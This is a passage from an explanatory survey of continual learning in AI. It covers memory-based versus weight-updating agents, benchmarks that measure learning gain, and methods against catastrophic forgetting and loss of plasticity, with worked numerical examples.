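*Continual Learning Exam* counts the system as having learned, because s changed even though θ did not. Silver and Sutton's broad definition from 2025 also covers this case. In 2026, however, Sutton said that a model whose weights never change does not learn. Abel and colleagues' definition could support either view, depending on what counts as a base behaviour. If "the frozen model with its notebook" is a single base behaviour, the system settled on it the day it was released. If each possible set of notes gives a different base behaviour, the system switches with every new note and may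 never stop switching.

Every learning system has some part that stays the same, so Sutton's stricter view needs a reason to treat weights differently from notes. The can-collecting robot's program never changed, but the robot clearly learned by changing only three stored numbers, which served as its notes.

A model whose weights are frozen can use its notes only through abilities it already has. It can record that the financial year starts in April, but it would be much harder to write down what a radiologist has learned to see from thousands of scans. Whether notes can capture everything experience teaches is an empirical question that a definition of "learning" can't settle.

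The definition of learning from experience affects what this path to AGI would require. If saving notes counts as learning, today's assistants already learn from experience, and the path that Silver and Sutton describe could consist of better versions of existing memory. If only changes to the weights count, the path requires systems that keep training while in use, and their developers have to stop new training from erasing old abilities.

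*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues for better memory. Without changing its base model, an agent could record what worked, revise notes that turn out to be wrong and improve its own rules for taking notes. People could read and correct what it had learned. The paper also argues that memory should be judged by whether it improves later actions, since an agent can recall a fact and still fail to use it. Its curves for how performance grows with memory are synthetic illustrations, so the argument still needs experimental evidence.

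Some experiments support the idea that an agent can learn from experience while its model stays frozen. *CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes such an agent, which added to a memory as it worked on tasks such as growing a plant in a simulated world. On repeated trials, it beat Reflexion, an earlier agent that also reflected on its failures in words, by 23 points. On new tasks, starting with its existing memory raised its first-attempt score by 13 points, and continuing to update that memory added another 7.

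Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* that how an agent organises its memory affects its performance. Their agent repaired code over 12 rounds and saved a new skill only if it passed tests. In 27 paired comparisons, an agent that kept separate skills for each type of task scored on average 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory and 0.063 higher than one with a single shared memory. The shared memory did slightly worse than a memory that was never updated because a lesson from one type of task could harm performance on another.

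### Why a high score does not show learning

Most benchmarks reset the model after each question, so they measure what it can do from a fresh start. Putting the questions in a sequence and letting the model remember them is not enough to test learning. The talk *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) gives the example of AIME problems. Solving one reveals little that helps with the next, so a model can answer them all well without learning anything from the earlier ones.

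A useful test therefore needs tasks that share a hidden structure, such as the layout of an unfamiliar database, and feedback that lets the agent infer it. The structure must also be specific to the test. Otherwise a model could already know it from pretraining, and a high score would not be evidence that it had learned from experience.

Even then, a strong model may score higher than a weaker one that learns more. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running each system twice on the same tasks. In one run the system keeps its experience, and in the other the researchers reset it before every task. The gain on task t is the difference between the two rewards:

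gₜ = rₜ(with experience) − rₜ(reset)

For example, two systems might answer five questions, each for a reward between 0 and 1.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, with experience | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| System A, reset | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| System B, with experience | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| System B, reset | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

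System A earns more reward on every question but gains nothing from experience. System B's gain rises steadily from 0 to 0.4. System B's reward falls between questions 3 and 4 only because question 4 is harder, as the reset run shows.

To compare results across tasks, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room that the system had left to improve:

normalised gain = (mean with experience − mean reset) / (maximum − mean reset)

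System B's normalised gain is (0.50 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 29%. System A is still the better choice for someone who needs five answers today. Normalising can also exaggerate small differences. A system that scores 0.90 after every reset and 0.95 with experience has a normalised gain of 50%.

### A test with hidden structure

Continual Learning Bench applies this measure to six kinds of work: exploring a database, adapting to a codebase, forecasting sales, monitoring radio signals, analysing disease studies and playing poker against opponents with exploitable habits. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that an agent could learn something useful from them.

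In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews stored under obscure names. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so the agent has to discard some of what it has learned and keep the rest.

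They tested leading models from early 2026, running each task five times. The simplest method kept the full transcript in the context. Others had the model keep its own notepad, used Mem0 to extract and search memories, or used ACE to keep a written playbook. Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents, summarised old parts of the conversation as it grew. Reward is relative to GPT-5.4 with resets, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

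| Method | Model | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 22.3% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 19.0% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 15.1% | $18.30 |
| Full transcript | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 3.5% | $31.50 |
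| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 4.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 8.0% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full transcript works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for the notepad and for ACE, which cost more than three times as much as the transcript with the same model, but not for Mem0, whose gain was level with the transcript's. The gap between the transcript and Claude Code is well within the margin of error, and the two have the same average gain on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard.

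The agents failed in different ways when conditions changed. The researchers separately measured the gain on the first task after each change, when an agent could rely only on older knowledge, and the gain on the tasks that followed. Sonnet with a notepad carried over the most knowledge but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with a transcript carried over almost nothing, so nearly all of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

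In the talk, Asawa describes an agent that forecast sales too high, overcorrected, and then went back to its original mistake. Another agent had a relevant note about a disease study but dismissed it because it thought the note belonged to a different study.

The gain measure can also mislead. On the database questions, much of the gain came from the agent with experience avoiding the zero scores that the reset agent often got. The sequences were also fairly short, mostly tens of tasks, which favours methods that keep everything in the context. No method that updates weights has been tested on the benchmark yet, so the results cannot show whether notes are enough.

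### Tasks that build on one another

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) examined how the order and choice of tasks affect such tests. It compared sequences designed so that an earlier solution, piece of evidence or procedure would be useful later with ordinary sequences that did not guarantee this. The tasks covered coding, research and reasoning, and the agents stored their experience in several kinds of external memory.

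The ordinary sequences barely separated good memory designs from bad ones, but on the controlled sequences agents differed much more clearly in how well they picked up new lessons. When tasks had little in common, memory often helped only slightly and sometimes made agents worse. So an agent that seems not to learn may have had nothing useful to learn, and a designer can make memory look useful by choosing closely related tasks.

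*Continual Learning Exam* uses related tasks from professional work. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels that an agent must pass in order. In one task, an engineer maintains an old processor design. The agent first lists the bug fixes the design lacks, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks the design's security and finally writes a notice to customers. Later levels reuse earlier findings, and the agent keeps its notes from one task to the next.

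The researchers tested 17 combinations of models and harnesses, all with frozen weights. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 42.2% of levels with one submission per level. When agents could revise a failed submission after some feedback, that combination's score rose to 47.7%, and the median improvement across all systems was 5.3 percentage points.

This improvement doesn't measure continual learning, because it combines the effect of feedback with that of a second attempt. The study also has no runs in which the agents lose their notes between tasks, which the paper says would be needed to isolate the effect of retained knowledge. A system could reach 47.7% through skill alone, like System A.

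The falling scores at later levels also do not show that agents fail to build on experience, because an agent that fails one level never reaches the next. With revisions allowed, Opus 5 passed the first level in 86% of tasks and all five levels in only 23%. Of the tasks in which it reached a given level, it passed 66% at the second level, 69% at the third, 85% at the fourth and 70% at the fifth, with no steady decline. These percentages are also hard to interpret, since the model reached later levels only in tasks that suited it.

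The harness had a large effect. All six models that ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw did better in Hermes-Agent, by about 11 percentage points on average when they could revise. As with Cheng and colleagues' code-repair agent, the same frozen model can get very different results depending on the software around it.

ARC-AGI-3, another benchmark whose levels unlock in order, has a narrower focus. Asawa and colleagues describe it as testing how an agent acquires skills within a single environment, not whether what it learns carries over when the environment changes.

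### New domains and changing facts

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests methods that change weights alongside methods that change only the model's instructions. It compares eight of them on the same small language model, Qwen3-8B. After each stage of training, the researchers tested the model on every stage, including those still to come. If Rᵢ,ⱼ is its accuracy on stage j after training on stage i, then

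forward transfer = average of (Rₖ₋₁,ₖ − R₀,ₖ), for k = 2 to K

This is the model's score on each stage just before it trains on that stage, minus the untrained model's score on the same stage. Like gain, it subtracts the starting ability.

In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, and then biology questions. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, raised its financial performance by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared after the biology stage. SDFT, which trains the model's weights while keeping it close to its previous version, was the only method that finished at or above the original score on all three subjects.

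The results differed when facts changed. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and collected facts that had changed and facts that had not. The stable facts were a control, because a method could learn the new facts by damaging the rest of the model's knowledge. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, measured how closely each answer matched the correct one.

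GEPA learned the changed facts best, reaching 0.24, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on stable facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, the group-based reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, improved on the changed facts by an average of 1.6 points without a matching loss on the stable ones. GEPA keeps the model's weights frozen, so the stable facts were still in the model, but new instructions made it less likely to use them. This is evidence against the view that frozen weights protect old knowledge.

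A third experiment asked the model to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. The signal was weak, and the untrained model was right about half the time. Here GRPO got worse, because random price movements often rewarded the wrong reasoning. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62%, but by then few later years were left to test.

Agents carried out chains of actions in a simulated Gmail account, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A written playbook raised a larger model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training Qwen3-8B's weights raised its success rate from 0% to 40%, but the training examples came from a stronger model, so this was closer to imitation than to learning from its own experience.

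The researchers conclude that changing the instructions is not enough in most of these situations. That is reasonable for a model with 8 billion weights, but larger models may make much better use of written notes. Larger models also have trouble with changing facts, however. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) tested 14 models and several memory systems on texts in which facts changed repeatedly, and found that both the models and the memory systems detected changes late and were easily distracted.

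### Agents that run machine-learning experiments

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked most carefully where an apparent gain came from. Five agents worked on nine families of machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the equation behind some data. Each family had three to five related problems, and the agents had 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and code from problem to problem, while another started afresh on each one.

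Besides the final result, the researchers measured how quickly agents found good solutions. They averaged the best score so far over the whole time budget B:

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ (best score by time t) dt

An agent that finds a solution worth 0.8 after 6 of its 30 minutes, and never improves on it, scores 0.8 × 24/30 = 0.64. An agent that finds the same solution after 15 minutes scores 0.40. The first agent scores 0.24 higher, although both end with the same result.

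By this measure, all five agents benefited from experience. To see why, the researchers repeated the comparison, starting the clock only once each agent had its first valid solution.

| Agent | Gain in speed measure | Same, from first valid solution | Gain in final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +6.6 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
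| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Most of the benefit disappeared. Kimi K3 took 18.7 minutes to produce its first valid solution without experience and 9.5 minutes with it, and this difference accounted for nearly all of its gain. When the researchers also subtracted the quality of the first solution, no agent had any advantage left. Experience helped the agents find a first solution sooner, or find a better one, but it did not make them better at improving that solution.

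Starting sooner is still useful, but the head start may come from reusing code and knowing how to submit an answer rather than from insight into the problems. The advantage also shrank from an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through to about 1 point at the deadline.

Sonnet 4.6 was the only agent whose final results improved substantially, and nearly nine-tenths of its average improvement came from two of the nine families, equation-finding and energy forecasting. The researchers ran most comparisons only once. When they ran GPT-5.6-Sol three times, its gain in the speed measure varied by up to 7.1 points, so the three smaller gains in that measure may be partly due to chance.

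Another control tested whether the content of the agents' notes mattered. On the energy problems, every agent started afresh but received written lessons from earlier problems, lessons from an unrelated series, or no lessons. For three of the four agents tested, first solutions were 2.6 to 5.9 points better with relevant lessons than with unrelated ones, but the relevant lessons also slowed their search. Relevant lessons did not consistently improve final results. In one case, a very specific lesson led Sonnet to stick with a weaker type of model.

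### Products that learn from their users

Cursor, a code editor built around language models, uses reinforcement learning to update a model's weights from data pooled across its users. *Continuous learning for agents is splitting into two worlds* (2026), an anonymous explainer, reports that running one version of the model and collecting the data to train the next takes one and a half to two hours. That is much shorter than the usual gap between model releases, but it shows only how soon experience reaches the weights. Measuring how much the model improves would require comparing the updated model with a frozen earlier copy on the same requests.

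Pooling also limits what such a model can learn. One programmer's correction has only a tiny effect on weights that everyone shares, so the updates are poorly suited to learning the conventions of one company's code, the kind of knowledge that Continual Learning Bench tests. They are better for lessons that apply to most users.

The memory features of chatbots and coding assistants instead keep separate notes for each user. Much of the published evidence about such systems concerns recall. The explainer cites a score of 91.6 that Mem0 reported for its own system on LoCoMo, a question-answering test about long conversations. A high score means that the system can find what a user said, but not that it does the user's next task better.

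Comparing an agent with and without memory is more informative. The explainer also cites ReasoningBank, a research system that stores lessons from earlier attempts, which scored 8.3 points higher on WebArena's web tasks than an agent without memory. *SCLATE* (2026) compares the built-in memory of Claude Code, Codex and Hermes with external systems such as Mem0, using ten models. The models used the same memory very differently, so a feature that helps users of one model may do little for users of another.

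## Why neural networks forget and stop learning

Updating a model's weights while people use it can damage the model. In Sequoia's interview, Javed explains that training a whole network on one new example harms what it had already learned, and that Cursor avoids this by pooling many users' data into one large batch. A system that learns from its own single stream of experience can't pool data this way.

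A neural network can lose earlier abilities when it trains on something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting. After long training, it can also become less able to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) also describes a temporary kind of forgetting, the stability gap, in which performance on old tasks drops sharply during a change of task and later recovers. A test taken right after the change can therefore overstate the permanent loss.

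### Forgetting with two weights

A single linear unit with two weights is enough to show forgetting. For the input (x₁, x₂), its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The first task is to output 1 for the input (1, 1), and the weights (0.5, 0.5) do this correctly. The second task is to output 0 for the input (1, 0), for which the unit currently outputs 0.5. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input:

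wᵢ ← wᵢ − α (output − target) xᵢ

Because x₂ is 0 in the second task, only w₁ changes. It falls to 0, which leaves the weights at (0, 0.5). The network now gets the second task right, but its output for (1, 1) has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

The weights (0, 1) would solve both tasks. Training on the second task alone can't find them, because that task's error doesn't depend on w₂, but alternating between the tasks does. In each row below, the unit has just trained on one task until it got that task right.

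| Task just trained | Weights | Output for (1, 1), target 1 | Output for (1, 0), target 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| First | (0.25, 0.75) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second | (0, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
| First | (0.125, 0.875) | 1 | 0.125 |
| Second | (0, 0.875) | 0.875 | 0 |

The remaining error halves with every round. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites a proof by Evron and colleagues that linear classifiers can also forget earlier tasks even when one set of weights would solve all of them.

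An update disturbs an old answer more when the two inputs overlap more. Here the overlap is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. If the first task had used the input (0, 1), the overlap would have been 0, and training on the second task would not have changed the answer to the first.

The unit forgot the first task but kept its plasticity, since it could relearn the task at once. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that even deep networks keep their plasticity if all their units are linear. But most networks use nonlinear units. A common type outputs its weighted sum when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If its weights drift until the sum is well below 0 for every input, the unit always outputs 0. A small change to its weights then has no effect on the error, so training can't revive the unit.

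### Replay, protection and separate modules

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into the new training data, as in the table above. It works well, but the store grows with experience. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that a model also has to rehearse more as it learns more. Privacy concerns may also prevent developers from keeping old data.

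A second remedy protects the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, the best-known method of this kind, adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the weight's old value, Fᵢ measures how sensitive the model's old outputs are to that weight, and λ sets the strength of the protection. In the two-weight example, both weights are equally important to the first task. With λ = 1 and a loss of half the squared error, training on the second task stops at (0.25, 0.5). The outputs are then 0.75 and 0.25, so the model is partly wrong on both tasks.

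The penalty fails because it treats each weight separately. The first task only needs w₁ and w₂ to add up to 1, so a penalty on changes to their sum would let the unit move to (0, 1). But such a penalty needs a number for every pair of weights, or about 10¹⁸ numbers for a model with a billion weights. Even the per-weight penalty requires extra computation and storage that are hard to provide in large-scale training, according to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Taming the Implicit* (2026) compared methods for training a model that handles both images and text, and found that elastic weight consolidation did no better than training on one task after another with no protection.

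The third remedy gives each task its own part of the network. One method removes the less useful weights after each task, freezes the rest, and uses the freed space to learn the next task. This protects old abilities, but the space eventually runs out. Adding small modules avoids that problem, but Lin and colleagues note that LoRA, a popular kind, forgets less but also learns less.

These drawbacks make it easy to misjudge a method. Meinert and colleagues note that an agent can look stable because it has stopped learning, because it replays everything, or because it has a separate model for every task. Replay and separate models avoid forgetting only by using increasing amounts of storage, capacity or computation.

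### Networks that stop learning

To measure loss of plasticity, researchers test whether a network learns its latest task as well as it learned earlier ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) made a long series of tasks from ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. For each task, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks didn't get harder, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

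Accuracy reached 88% on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it had fallen to about the level of a linear network or below, whatever the step size. In an earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), accuracy fell from 89% to 77%.

A second experiment used an 18-layer network and CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The network started with five classes and received five more at a time, while continuing to train on the old ones. Since more classes make the problem harder, the researchers compared the network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The original network was more accurate at first, fell behind after 40 classes, and was 5% less accurate by the end.

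The third experiment used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO, a standard algorithm, did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When the friction never changed, its performance still collapsed after rising for about 3 million steps, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. A reinforcement learning agent's data changes whenever its behaviour changes, so it can lose plasticity even in a fixed environment.

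In the failing networks, many units had stopped responding, others had become similar to one another, and the weights had grown. Two existing methods helped. L2 regularisation pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every step, and Shrink and Perturb also adds small random changes. Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, did best overall. It does the following after each training example.

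1. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, computes the error and adjusts all the weights.
2. The algorithm updates a running score of how much each hidden unit contributes. If h is the unit's output and the w are its outgoing weights, the score is u ← 0.99u + 0.01 |h| Σ|w|.
3. It counts the units that have existed for longer than a set number of updates, and adds a tiny fraction of that count to a running total for the layer.
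4. When the total passes 1, it replaces the lowest-scoring of these units. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, and the total drops by 1.

For example, a unit with an output of 0.8 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.25 contributes 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A unit with the same outgoing weights but an output of 0.1 contributes only 0.075, so the algorithm would replace it first. Because the new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, it doesn't affect the network's predictions until training changes them. Its score also starts at zero, so without a minimum age the algorithm would immediately replace it. In the CIFAR-100 network, the last layer had 512 units and the fraction replaced at each update was 10⁻⁵, or about one unit every 200 updates.

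Continual backpropagation kept its accuracy over thousands of ImageNet tasks and removed the gap on CIFAR-100. The ant kept improving for all 50 million steps on the unchanging floor, but this experiment also used some L2 regularisation because the results otherwise depended heavily on the settings.

This is strong evidence that small and medium-sized networks can keep their plasticity. The experiments barely tested forgetting, because the ImageNet tests never returned to old tasks and the CIFAR-100 network kept training on its old classes.

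### A step size for every weight

Sutton, a co-author of that study, nevertheless says in the Sequoia interview that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the right algorithm. He proposes combining a supply of new units, as in continual backpropagation, with a separate step size for every weight. The can-collecting robot, by contrast, used one step size, 0.5, for all its estimates. Sutton wants most weights to have tiny step sizes, so that a new example barely changes them, while a few change quickly.

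The system has to learn these step sizes as well as the weights. For instance, it can raise a weight's step size when recent corrections point in the same direction and lower it when they cancel out.

The two-weight example shows a limit of this idea. No choice of step sizes lets the unit learn the second task without spoiling the first, because w₁ is the only weight that the second task can change. But learned step sizes could help when the first task comes back. If w₁ has a step size near zero, relearning the first task changes only w₂ and takes the unit almost directly to (0, 1). Learned step sizes therefore seem to need either old tasks that recur or a network with enough units to store new knowledge in weights that old tasks don't use.

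Javed doesn't think developers could simply apply these algorithms to an existing language model. The model would have to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge, so training would have to start from scratch. Sutton hopes to have the combined method working within the next couple of years.

### Learning from one example at a time

The size of each update matters most in streaming reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from each step of experience once and then discards it. Q-learning originally worked this way. Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms instead store past steps in a buffer and train on batches drawn from it.

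In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) cut the buffer to a single step and ran three standard algorithms on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks. Even with the best of 30 settings for each task, typical performance was close to that of random actions. Q-learning and another classic streaming method also failed when they used deep networks.

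The researchers call this failure the stream barrier, and they overcame it with a set of changes called Stream-X. They rescale the inputs and rewards to a standard range. They also rescale the values inside each layer, which is called layer normalisation, and start the network with few connections so that each update affects less of it. Finally, they limit the change to each weight. If u is the proposed change, then

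v ← max(βv, |u|) and w ← w + αu / v

(leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Since v is never smaller than |u|, one surprising event can't move any weight by more than α. With the same settings for every task, Stream-X algorithms often did about as well as algorithms with buffers.

They also kept working when the environment changed. On an ant task where the floor alternated between high and low friction every 2 million steps, a Stream-X agent did at least as well each time a surface returned as it had the time before. The performance of SAC, the best-known buffer-based algorithm for such tasks, collapsed after the first change and didn't recover. The test doesn't show whether the streaming agent remembered how to walk on each surface or just relearned it quickly. In another demonstration, a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory learned to play Pong from pixels,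 raising its win rate from about 45% to 97% over 500,000 steps.

Layer normalisation was critical for some of these tasks, but Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made loss of plasticity worse. They may have tested a different technique. An earlier version of their paper names batch normalisation, which rescales values using a whole batch of examples, while layer normalisation uses one example at a time.

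A later method, by Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, first decides how much the output should change and then works out the step size. To remove a fraction η of the error in a value estimate V, it uses

α = η / ‖∇V‖²

where ∇V measures how sensitive the estimate is to each weight. For a linear unit, ‖∇V‖² is the sum of the squared inputs. With a fixed step size of 0.1, an input of (1, 1) removes 20% of the error, but an input of (10, 10) changes the output by 20 times the error and badly overshoots. With η = 0.2, both remove 20%. This method, too, often matched algorithms with buffers.

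Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) note in *Squeezing More from the Stream* that streaming agents need a lot of experience because they use each step once and then discard it. Their method gets more out of each step by also training the agent to predict its own future internal representations. Some physical tasks remain hard. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) describes four-legged walking as inefficient to learn from scratch from a stream.

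### Scale as a partial cure

Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that these failures are much less serious for large pretrained models. Developers train language models in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before.

Lampinen gives several reasons why it does. Larger networks have less interference between tasks, partly because different tasks change different weights. In the two-weight example, this means the tasks' inputs overlap less. Pretrained networks also forget less than networks trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with size. Some apparent forgetting affects only the final layers, and retraining those can recover the old ability. For plasticity, simple measures such as layer normalisation and weight decay already help a lot.

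The two sides largely agree on plasticity. Weight decay is close to L2 regularisation, which let Dohare and colleagues' network keep improving for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. Dohare and colleagues also say that loss of plasticity may not appear over a small number of tasks. A language model's training has only a handful of stages.

Sutton and Lampinen differ more on forgetting, and neither has decisive evidence. Sutton's combined solution hasn't been shown to work on a large model. Lampinen's argument relies on training that people plan carefully and check at each stage, which is very different from making thousands of small updates while a model is in use. Lin and colleagues found that such updates can severely damage a pretrained model with 1.3 billion weights. That model is small by current standards, and a much larger one might forget less.

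Lampinen thinks the bigger remaining problem is transfer. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better as a result. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, but they don't learn a new field as efficiently as that much training would suggest.

### Changing only a few memory slots

A language model uses most of its weights for every answer, so almost any update can affect unrelated knowledge. Lin and colleagues replaced one of their model's layers with a table of a million memory slots. The model looks up only a few slots for each token, so training can store a new fact in a small part of the table.

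Some slots serve general purposes, such as grammar, and changing those would still cause forgetting. The researchers therefore compare how often the model uses each slot on the new text with how often it uses it on 1,000 batches of ordinary text:

score = (slot's share of lookups on the new text) × log(1,001 / (1 + number of ordinary batches that use the slot))

A slot that receives 4% of the lookups and appears in nine of the ordinary batches scores 0.04 × log(1,001 / 10), or about 0.18. A slot with 10% of the lookups that appears in every ordinary batch scores 0. Only the highest-scoring slots change, and the rest of the model stays frozen.

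The model learned 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time. Its score on a separate set of questions then fell by 11% with sparse updating, 71% with a LoRA module, and 89% with training of all the weights. With sparse updating, the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other methods. In a second test on 1,824 passages of text, it learned the new material equally well with each method and again forgot much less with sparse updating.

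The original method needs a model with memory slots from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pretrained models and also reports little forgetting.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation

How much a model forgets also depends on where its training answers come from. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a language model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They compared imitating given answers with on-policy reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns from its own attempts. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, the model trained with RL had kept much more of its old ability.

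Their explanation is that RL strengthens answers the model already gives some of the time, while imitation can pull it towards answers it would almost never give. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's probabilities p₀ and the trained model's probabilities p:

KL = Σ p₀(y) log [ p₀(y) / p(y) ]

The sum runs over possible answers y to questions from the new task, and it is zero if nothing has changed. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, the researchers worked out which correct labels required the smallest change to the model. Imitating those labels caused less forgetting than RL, so RL's advantage seems to come from staying close to the original model, not from the reward itself.

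The two-weight example shows why the measure can fail. The weights (0, 0.5) and (0, 1) give the same output on the second task, so no measurement on that task can tell them apart, yet only one has forgotten the first task. Luo and colleagues make the same point for language models. They prove a limit on forgetting that depends on D, the average change per token on the old task's questions:

loss of expected reward on the old task ≤ B √(H D / 2)

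B is the range of possible rewards and H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 100 tokens, D must be at most 0.0002 to guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1. A divergence on the new task can substitute for D only if the two tasks are similar.

Luo and colleagues also argue that earlier tests understated forgetting because they used old datasets that the models had probably seen in pretraining. They trained models on five recent visual reasoning tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and found catastrophic forgetting with standard RL too. Their method records which weights changed most during each task and penalises further changes to them. It reduced forgetting at three model sizes without storing old data.

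Most other comparisons also suggest that models usually forget less when trained with RL than with imitation. In *TSRL* (2026), models trained with RL alone retained earlier skills best over three successive agent tasks. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that large robot models forgot little when they learned tasks in sequence by RL, but their performance fell sharply when imitation replaced it. RL doesn't prevent forgetting, though. In *Taming the Implicit*, models trained with RL kept most of their abilities through the early stages of a sequence, then forgot a lot after training on mathematics and logic.

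It can even cause forgetting within a single task. With the group-based method that DeepSeek used, the model learns nothing from a question if its answers to that question are all right or all wrong. The questions it learns from therefore change as it improves, and it may gradually forget solutions it found earlier. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by collecting the successful answers from an RL run and training new copies of the model on them, either in their original order or shuffled.

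For one model with 3 billion weights, the copy trained on answers in their original order solved 53.2% of coding problems, and its success rate on each problem averaged 12.4 points below its earlier peak on that problem. The copy trained on shuffled answers solved 57.0%, and its average gap was 4.3 points. A learning agent can't shuffle answers it hasn't found yet, but replaying past successes during RL also reduced forgetting.

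### A model as its own teacher

On-policy RL needs a reward, which many tasks lack. SDFT, the self-distillation method from the previous section's comparison on changing facts, needs only example answers (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*). One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the question and an expert's answer. Another copy, the student, sees only the question and writes its own answer. Training then moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. The student learns from its own output, as in RL, but gets guidance on every token instead of one reward at the end.

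This works if a model with an example in its input is a good teacher. On a test of tool use, the model solved 42% of problems by itself and 100% with the examples. With the examples, it also behaved much more like the original model than a model trained by imitation did.

A single model learned to answer science questions, use tools and reason about medicine, one after another, while keeping its earlier skills. When trained by imitation instead, it lost each skill once training on the next began. In another test, the model studied natural disasters that had happened after its pretraining. It answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly and 98% of questions that used the facts indirectly. After imitation, it scored 80% on both.

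The method took about four times as long as imitation. It also depends on how well the model can learn from its input. It did worse than imitation on a model with 3 billion weights, but scored four points higher with 7 billion and seven points higher with 14 billion. It did well on new facts here, but in the earlier comparison on Wikipedia it halved a model's score on facts that had not changed, so a method that keeps skills in one test may not keep facts in another.

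### Learning while reading

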